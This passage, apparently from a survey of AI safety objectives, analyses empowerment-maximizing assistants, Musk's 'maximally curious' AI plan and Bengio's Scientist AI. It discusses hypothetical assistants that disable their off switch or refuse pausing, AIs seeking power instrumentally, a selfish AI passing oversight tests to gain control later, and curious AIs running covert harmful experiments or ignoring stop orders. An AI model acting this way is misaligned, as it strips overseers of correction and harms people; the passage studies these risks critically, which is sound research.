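The percentages also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. A random assistant sometimes frees people by accident, and one that can freeze the bystander presumably does so occasionally, which makes a trained assistant look better in the last row. The bystanders also couldn't learn to avoid the assistant or complain about it. But giving the assistant more power didn't always increase the harm. The empowerment maximizer did less damage when it could move any box, and Yang and colleagues suggest this is because it had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

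The natural remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals, and the choice to weight the two people equally was arbitrary.

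### Counting the goals a person can reach

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham change the measure as well as whose options count. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a goal is any set of states that a person might want to bring about. Let $V_h(s,g)$ be the probability that person $h$ would achieve goal $g$ from state $s$ if they pursued it. Their power is

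$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The AI never tries to find out which goal the person has. The exponent $\zeta$, which Heitzig and Potham usually set to 2, gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2(1^2+1^2)=1$ bit of power. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, can reach any of four goals with probability 1/2 and has $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits of power.

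The probabilities come from a model of how people behave, including their habits, mistakes and social norms. In this model, people also prepare for the worst the AI could do without breaking a promise. The AI can therefore increase people's power by making binding commitments, for example by labeling its buttons and always responding to them as labeled.

Heitzig and Potham don't want the AI to maximize this measure strictly, because any formula for power will miss something important, and a strict maximizer might sacrifice whatever it misses. Instead, the AI chooses at random, with a preference for better actions:

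$$\pi(a)\propto\left(-Q(s,a)\right)^{-\beta}$$

All the scores $Q$ are negative, and those closer to zero are better. If two actions score −1 and −2, the AI takes the better one 67% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 97% of the time with $\beta=5$. This randomness gives only limited protection. If the action with the better score is a disaster that the formula misses, the AI with $\beta=5$ still takes it 97% of the time. If the scores are right, the same AI has about a 95% chance of taking the worse action at least once in 100 such choices. A lower $\beta$ reduces the first risk and increases the second.

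The next problem is how to add up power across people. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive an answer from a list of conditions, such as treating everyone alike and preferring a more equal distribution. If $I_h$ is a person's individual power, the total at one moment is

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Suppose two people have 1 bit each and $\xi=1$, so the fair total is 0. If the AI takes away one person's only bit, the total stays below 0 however much power the other person gains. Under a plain sum, which Yang and colleagues tried, the exchange would count as an improvement as soon as the other person gained more than 1 bit. But with three people who have 1 bit each, the fair total starts at about −0.58 and rises to almost 0 if one person loses their last bit and the other two gain a lot. Protecting one person's last bit against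 gains by $k$ others requires $\xi\ge\log_2(k+1)$. For a world of 8 billion people that is about 33, and at that value the objective depends almost entirely on the least powerful people.

Heitzig and Potham then work out how an AI with this objective would behave in simple mathematical models. The AI limits the number of options it offers. Suppose a person picks the option they want about 20 times as often as any particular wrong one. With 19 options, they get what they want 53% of the time and have 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, they get it only 17% of the time and have 1.5 bits. Ordinary empowerment would rise to 6.6 bits with 100 options, because it assumes that people don't make mistakes. The AI also sometimes asks for confirmation. If people give the wrong command 10% of the time and lose 1% for each step of delay, it would ask twice in total, once for the order and once to confirm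 it.

The same objective also leads to less welcome behaviors. The AI might give people false beliefs about how others will act, if that helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham suggest that penalizing the AI for causing such beliefs might help, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

### A control panel on which the measures disagree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment to the ability to reach goals through a third quantity, goal revelation. It is the amount an observer would learn about a person's goal $G$ by watching what happens, written $\xi$ for the sequence of states. They prove that

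$$B\;\le\; I(G;\xi)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}_{human}$$

where $I(A\to\xi)$ is the influence the person's actions $A$ actually exert and $B$ is a lower limit that rises with the power measure of Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper. If people can reliably reach their goals, they must have some empowerment. But empowerment doesn't guarantee that they can reach any goal at all.

For example, a person wants to go through one of four doors, each equally likely to be the one they want, and an assistant can install one of four control panels. The person presses a button once, choosing the one whose label matches their door.

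| Panel | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 buttons for decorative lamps, doors locked | 4 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| One button per door, all labels wrong | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0% |
| One button per door, right labels, works 70% of the time | 1.4 bits | 1.4 bits | 70% |
| One button per door, right labels, always works | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

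An assistant that maximizes empowerment installs the lamps. One that maximizes goal revelation avoids them, because using them reveals nothing about which door the person wants. But it is indifferent between correct and wrong labels, since each goal leads to a different door either way. It would even prefer the wrong labels to the panel that works 70% of the time. Only the last column ranks the panels sensibly.

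The second panel is a mild version of the encryption box. Each button has a definite effect, so a person with a list of the true connections could use the panel. Empowerment includes that ability even if the person doesn't have the list. The panel is the milder case because a person would soon work out the connections of four buttons, whereas they would never break good encryption.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. Every outcome was a possible goal and no labels were wrong, which should have favored agreement, but the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 58% of the environments. They don't claim that any of the measures is a safe objective. A measure that counts reachable goals depends on a list of possible goals, and an AI that could influence the list might fill it with goals that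 are easy to provide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, assesses whether a conversation distorts a user's beliefs or replaces their values with the AI's, rather than counting options.

### Does the assistant still seek power?

An AI whose goal counts only people's options has no built-in reason to want any for itself, but it still has an instrumental one, because an assistant with more resources can usually do more for people. In the pendulum experiment with a helper, the helper was more useful when it was stronger. Cannell's essay says that altruistic agents would also seek power for themselves at first, and he expects such an AI to put its early effort into improving itself. Heitzig and Potham add that an AI could unintentionally gain more power than the people it helps. For example, if it does research and reports everything it finds, some of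 the results may make sense only to the AI.

Whether an assistant with this goal would keep its off switch can depend on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a person can bring about two outcomes alone and eight with the assistant's help, so the assistant raises their empowerment from 1 bit to 3. A pause button adds a ninth outcome and raises it to 3.17 bits, so the assistant has a reason to provide one. A button that destroys the assistant adds the same 0.17 bits, but pressing it lowers the person's empowerment by 2 bits at every later step. If the person has a 1% chance of pressing it at each step, there is a 63% chance that they will have pressed it within 100 steps, and their expected loss by then is about 1.3 bits per step. This is more than the 0.17 bits the button adds, so an assistant that plans that far ahead would prefer to disable it.

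Heitzig and Potham reach the same conclusion with their own measure. Their AI usually prevents people from destroying it but lets them pause it, unless it expects them to use the buttons too often or they depend on it too much. The last condition is worrying because a better assistant makes a bigger difference to people's power and so has more reason to refuse to be paused. Heitzig and Potham list self-protection among the likely behaviors and leave open whether it is undesirable.

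Instrumental power-seeking has limits that built-in power-seeking lacks. If the person can use a key as well as the assistant can, the assistant has no reason to keep it. The assistant also has a reason to obey, since every command it reliably follows gives the person another option. Cannell imagines that once people can run their minds on computers, the AI might give them all its computing power and have no further reason to exist. But until then, the AI decides whether people would do better holding the power themselves, and an AI much more capable than they are may keep concluding that they wouldn't.

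If the AI's measure of power were wrong, people would need to be able to correct it. Cannell considers that ability useful only if the AI starts with the wrong goal, or with a mixture of empowerment and learned values. Since he accepts that empowerment alone is incomplete, the ability seems useful for his own proposal.

He also argues that a selfish AI and an altruistic one could have almost the same design, differing in whose future the AI uses to calculate empowerment. Cannell finds this encouraging because research on one kind also advances the other. It also means that a small mistake in identifying the person to empower could turn a helper into an agent that seeks power for itself. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, but they say their own method doesn't pose it.

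Such a mistake would be hard to notice, because an AI that helps humans and one that serves itself would both begin by gathering knowledge and resources. Cannell suggests testing AIs in simulated worlds and inspecting their internals. One useful test would offer the AI a resource that its user could use equally well, and record whether the AI handed it over. A helpful AI would have no reason to refuse, but neither would a selfish AI that recognized the test and expected to gain more control later by passing it.

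## Making an AI maximally curious as a safety plan

When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, and would try above all to understand the universe. This goal doesn't mention people, so the AI wouldn't have to measure their options, as an AI that empowers people must. Such an AI would be close to a knowledge seeker, though Musk gave no formula for curiosity.

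### The case for a curious AI

Musk believes that nobody can realistically stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, though he says he would pause it if he could (remarks quoted in Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, 2023). Someone therefore has to choose a goal for such an AI. Musk objects to programming in morality because people would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worries that an AI with a detailed description of good behavior would need only a small change to do the opposite, which is known as the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's evil double in Nintendo's games.

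A curious AI would have its own reason to keep people around. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports a talk in which Musk said that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids combined are probably less so. An AI that knew enough physics could predict a lot about a rock on Mars without visiting it, but it would have to watch people to find out what they do next.

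In a February 2026 interview with John Collison and Dwarkesh Patel on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Musk added that an AI would gain little by eliminating humanity. It could build only slightly more robots, he said, and it would lose the chance to see how people develop. Less than a billionth of the sun's light reaches Earth, so an AI that could use the rest would give up very little by leaving Earth alone. An extra copy of a robot also adds hardly any information. This is the strongest version of the argument, and it only requires the AI to value people more than the little it would gain by replacing them.

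### How Musk describes the aim now

Musk has kept the idea but often words it differently. In late 2025 he named "truth and beauty and curiosity" as the three most important things for AI, according to Newsio's *elon musk lists his three most important ingredients for ai* (2025). In October 2026 he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that truth-seeking and curiosity were still the most important principles for making AI safe. In Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of that interview, he also warns that a model forced to accept contradictory statements as true might behave in extreme and unpredictable ways.

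Musk explained his reasoning most fully on Cheeky Pint. He argued that an AI can't understand the universe unless it exists, so it would want intelligence to last longer and spread further. It would also want to know where humanity is going, and so would want humanity to continue. The first step is the usual argument for instrumental self-preservation and expansion, which safety researchers give as a warning. Musk treats it as an advantage because he expects humanity to continue alongside the AI. He doesn't expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent, and he offers the plan as a way to improve the odds of a good outcome, not guarantee one.

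Patel asked how xAI would deal with reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. Musk described tools for tracing a mistake back to individual neurons, and reinforcement learning "against reality", in which an AI designs a technology and then tests whether it works. Neither rewards curiosity. The AI would earn as much for a working engine on the hundredth test as on the first, so by the criterion that Aubret and colleagues suggest, the reward is extrinsic. Patel pointed out that an AI could get the physics right and still deceive people about what it had done.

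Researchers have published methods that train video-game agents on curiosity alone, but for language models, a method such as CDE adds a curiosity bonus to a reward for correct answers. In the interview, Musk presented understanding the universe as xAI's mission but didn't say how to measure or reward it in training. He also said he would remind Grok, xAI's chatbot, to expand human consciousness. That might help, but curiosity was supposed to make programming in such a value unnecessary.

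### Interesting but badly treated

Alexander is somewhat fond of the plan but argues that it wouldn't work, and that the result would be bad if it did. Several of his objections depend on exactly what the AI's curiosity objective measures.

| Objection | Information gain | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|
| The AI might treat people badly | Holds | Holds |
| It would lose interest in people | Holds | Holds |
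| It could study simulations instead | Fails for an ideal agent | Holds |
| It would prefer random noise | Fails | Fails, but an encryption device would score highly |
| It would prefer an empty solar system | Fails | Fails |
| Training might produce a different goal | Holds | Holds |

Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually harms the flies. A curious AI might decide that suffering is more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

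An AI that maximizes information gain would favor control groups. Suppose a village has a disease, and the AI considers two hypotheses equally likely: a vitamin cures the disease, or the disease is about to disappear by itself. If the AI gives everyone the vitamin, everyone recovers under both hypotheses and it learns nothing. If it withholds the vitamin from half the village, that half stays ill under the first hypothesis and recovers under the second, so the AI learns which is true and gains 1 bit of information. Medical researchers run trials like this too, but they ask for consent and may stop early if the treatment clearly works. KL-KSA, the ideal agent that maximizes information gain, would ask for consent only if asking helped it learn. An agent rewarded for compression progress would have a similar reason to run the trial, since the results could reveal a pattern that shortens its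 records of the disease.

When Patel compared people's future position to that of chimpanzees today, Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead created protected areas for them. In Huxiu's translation of the Isaacson interview, Musk predicted that a superintelligence would probably watch people from a distance in much the same way. But people protect chimpanzees largely because some people care what happens to the animals, and curiosity has led people to keep chimpanzees in laboratories.

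### How long people would stay interesting

Alexander expects a curious AI to move on from human flourishing once it has learned what it wants to know. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, but he writes that they went back to less pleasant experiments once they found out.

This objection holds for KL-KSA whenever its initial beliefs have finite entropy, because it then has only a finite amount to learn. People's behavior can stay unpredictable without giving it anything more to learn. Once KL-KSA has learned that someone chooses tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on the rest, with no further pattern, it learns nothing from the next choice.

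Compression progress runs out too, and Schmidhuber himself expects AIs to lose interest in life once they understand it.

Musk's best reply is his question about where humanity will go. If even a very capable AI can't predict the answer, it has to watch what people do over time to find out. This gives a knowledge seeker a reason to keep some people alive, but it doesn't determine how many or in what conditions. If the AI could learn as much from a colony of 10,000 people as from 8 billion, keeping the others alive would add nothing to its score.

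### Simulations, robots and other uses for Earth

Simulating people may also take fewer resources than preserving them. Alexander imagines an AI that dissects a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then simulates people, perhaps as crudely as a city-building game simulates its citizens.

A simulation can't replace the real world for KL-KSA. It has unlimited computing power, so it has already worked out what each of its hypotheses implies, and it can learn which one is true only by observing the real world. But once it has learned that, it has no further use for people.

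An agent with limited computing power can learn from running a simulation, just as it can from studying old data. Suppose sustaining a real town takes 100 units of energy a year and yields 50 bits of compression progress, while running a simulated town takes 1 unit and yields 5 bits. If the simulations differ enough that the agent keeps learning from each one, 100 units spent on them yield 500 bits. The agent would then make more compression progress if it stopped supporting the town and spent the energy on simulations.

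Patel asked whether humans are the most interesting collection of atoms, and Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that a maximizing AI compares people with every possible alternative, not just rocks. Musk had assumed that robots would all be identical, but the AI could make them different.

Whether varied robots would be more interesting also depends on how interest is measured. KL-KSA could largely predict how robots it had designed would behave, so it would learn little from them. An agent with less computing power might learn a lot.

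Scientific instruments are a more serious rival to humans as a source of information for KL-KSA. Alexander predicts, partly as a joke, that the AI would eventually take Earth apart to build a really big particle accelerator. Suppose that studying people would yield 5 bits and the accelerator 20. If the AI can build the accelerator just as quickly from material elsewhere, it gets all 25 bits by leaving Earth alone, as Musk's argument suggests. But if fetching that material causes a delay that halves the accelerator's value to the AI, sparing Earth is worth only 15 bits (5 from people and 10 from the accelerator), while using Earth is worth 20. Musk's argument therefore works only if the AI is patient or has other material nearby.

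### Noise and empty space

Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity give the highest score to something people would find very boring. If the definition is based on complexity, for example, the AI might try to replace people with random noise. This problem affects entropy seekers and agents rewarded for prediction error, but not agents that seek information gain or compression progress.

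He also imagines an AI whose goal is to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. It might destroy the solar system to be certain that it knew everything about what was left. Mowshowitz makes the related point that Musk's question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

These objections apply to an AI whose goal is to minimize its uncertainty about the current state of the world. Suppose there are 100 closed rooms, each containing an unknown object. An AI scored on its remaining uncertainty about the rooms can get a perfect score by destroying everything in them without looking. If it were instead scored on what it learns about the original objects, it would have to open the doors, and would gain nothing by destroying the objects unseen. For the same reason, if KL-KSA wiped out humanity, it couldn't find out how humanity would have developed.

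The formal measures do better here than Alexander expected, but compression progress has its own odd maximum, Yudkowsky's encryption device. Alexander also wonders what would happen if the most complex thing about people turned out to be how their fingerprints form, and pictures an AI growing a trillion fingers in vats. Neither measure reflects which facts matter to people, so both count a bit about fingerprints as much as a bit about music or history.

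### Getting curiosity into the AI

All of this assumes that developers can give an AI the goal they intend. Alexander doubts that they can. Suppose they reward an AI whenever it does something that looks curious, and it goes on to discover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to Neptune's moons. Many goals would produce this behavior, including some that would lead to disaster once the AI had more power.

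A reward calculated from changes in the AI's own beliefs would help a little, since nobody would have to judge which actions looked curious. But the AI might still learn to want something that merely accompanied the reward during training. Alexander acknowledges that every proposed goal has this problem, but thinks curiosity makes it worse in several ways. Developers would get less practice, because a maximally curious AI isn't much use for office work. The AI may also prefer studying insects to helping with AI safety. Finally, he suspects that the goals closest to the good kind of curiosity are unusually bad ones, and worries that an AI pursuing them might vivisect people.

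He would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be maximally curious, and order it to stop if it started dissecting people. A KL-KSA might disobey the order to stop, because obeying would mean giving up whatever it still expected to learn.

Alexander also rejects the argument from the Waluigi effect, the idea that training an AI to be good risks producing an evil one. He had seen little evidence for it in the chatbots of 2023. He also argues that, even if the effect is real, training an AI to be curious should also risk producing one that hates anything interesting and prefers moon dust to cities.

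Seeking truth doesn't give an AI the missing values either. On Cheeky Pint, Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries while working for those governments. Musk replied that they were stuck in systems they couldn't escape. That may excuse some of the physicists, but it supports Patel's point that being right about physics didn't determine how their work was used.

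### Scientist AI: understanding without a goal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also want an AI that understands the world, but they don't want it to act. In their proposed system, Scientist AI, a world model generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it to help with research or to check the actions that other AIs propose. The paper presents Scientist AI as a research plan, without equations.

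The plan calls for a training objective with a single best solution: giving each answer its correct probability given the data. A standard example is the logarithmic score, which imposes a penalty of $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the system gave to what turned out to be true. Suppose the data support a 70% chance of rain. Answering 70% gives the lowest expected penalty, 0.88 bits, while answering 90% gives 1.10 bits.

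In the example of the archive whose only door is inside the workshop, Scientist AI's best answer when asked which of the eight hypotheses the report supports is a probability of 1/8 for each. It is trained to give the best answer from the data it has, and getting into the archive isn't one of the possible answers, so it has no reason to go and get more data. KL-KSA, with the same beliefs, takes over the workshop because it expects to gain 3 bits of information. Bengio and colleagues note that more computing power would bring Scientist AI's answers closer to the correct probabilities, but only more or better data would reduce the uncertainty itself.

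A system that only makes predictions can still influence the world if people read them. Suppose an election is even, but publishing a forecast that one candidate has a 95% chance of winning would discourage the other side enough to make the forecast correct. A system rewarded for accuracy after publication would have an expected penalty of 1 bit for the honest 50% forecast and 0.29 bits for the self-fulfilling one. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world. They would also ask the system to predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence.

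They call the design safe by construction, but their strongest guarantees apply only as computing power grows without limit. A network trained with a realistic amount would only approximate the right probabilities, so Alexander's worry about unintended goals still applies. Their plan includes ways to keep hidden goals from developing, but they would have to show that these work in a trained system.

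### Who chooses the experiments?

Science also needs experiments, and Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions are enough to design them, without training an agent by reinforcement learning. One way is to list possible experiments, have the system predict their results under each theory, and calculate each experiment's expected information gain. KL-KSA maximizes the same quantity, but here a person decides how to use it.

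The person can also ask how likely each experiment is to cause harm. For the village with the disease, the answers might look like this:

| Experiment | Expected information gain | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Study old medical records | 0.1 bits | Almost none |
| Run a trial with volunteers | 0.8 bits | 0.1% |
| Secretly withhold the vitamin from half the village | 1 bit | 40% |

KL-KSA would choose the secret experiment. A person who accepts at most a 1% chance of serious harm would choose the trial with volunteers. But a limit on each experiment doesn't limit the total risk. If a laboratory ran 1,000 independent experiments, each with a 0.1% chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm would be about 63%.

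The recommendations also depend on how many steps the system is asked to plan. It won't recommend the workshop if asked for the single most informative step, but it may if asked for the best ten-step plan. A thousand-step plan might include securing an electricity supply or making sure that nobody interrupts the research. The system gains nothing if someone follows the plan, but a person who approves it without reading it carefully might give a laboratory the same means of control that a knowledge-seeking agent would try to get.

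If a program automatically carries out each recommendation and reports the result back, the combined system is an agent that acts in order to learn, without anyone approving its actions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and feeding it the results. They propose technical guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent this. They also expect competition between companies and between countries to favor more autonomous systems. A laboratory that waits for a person to approve every experiment will usually be slower than one that doesn't, so its operators will have a reason to stop requiring approval.
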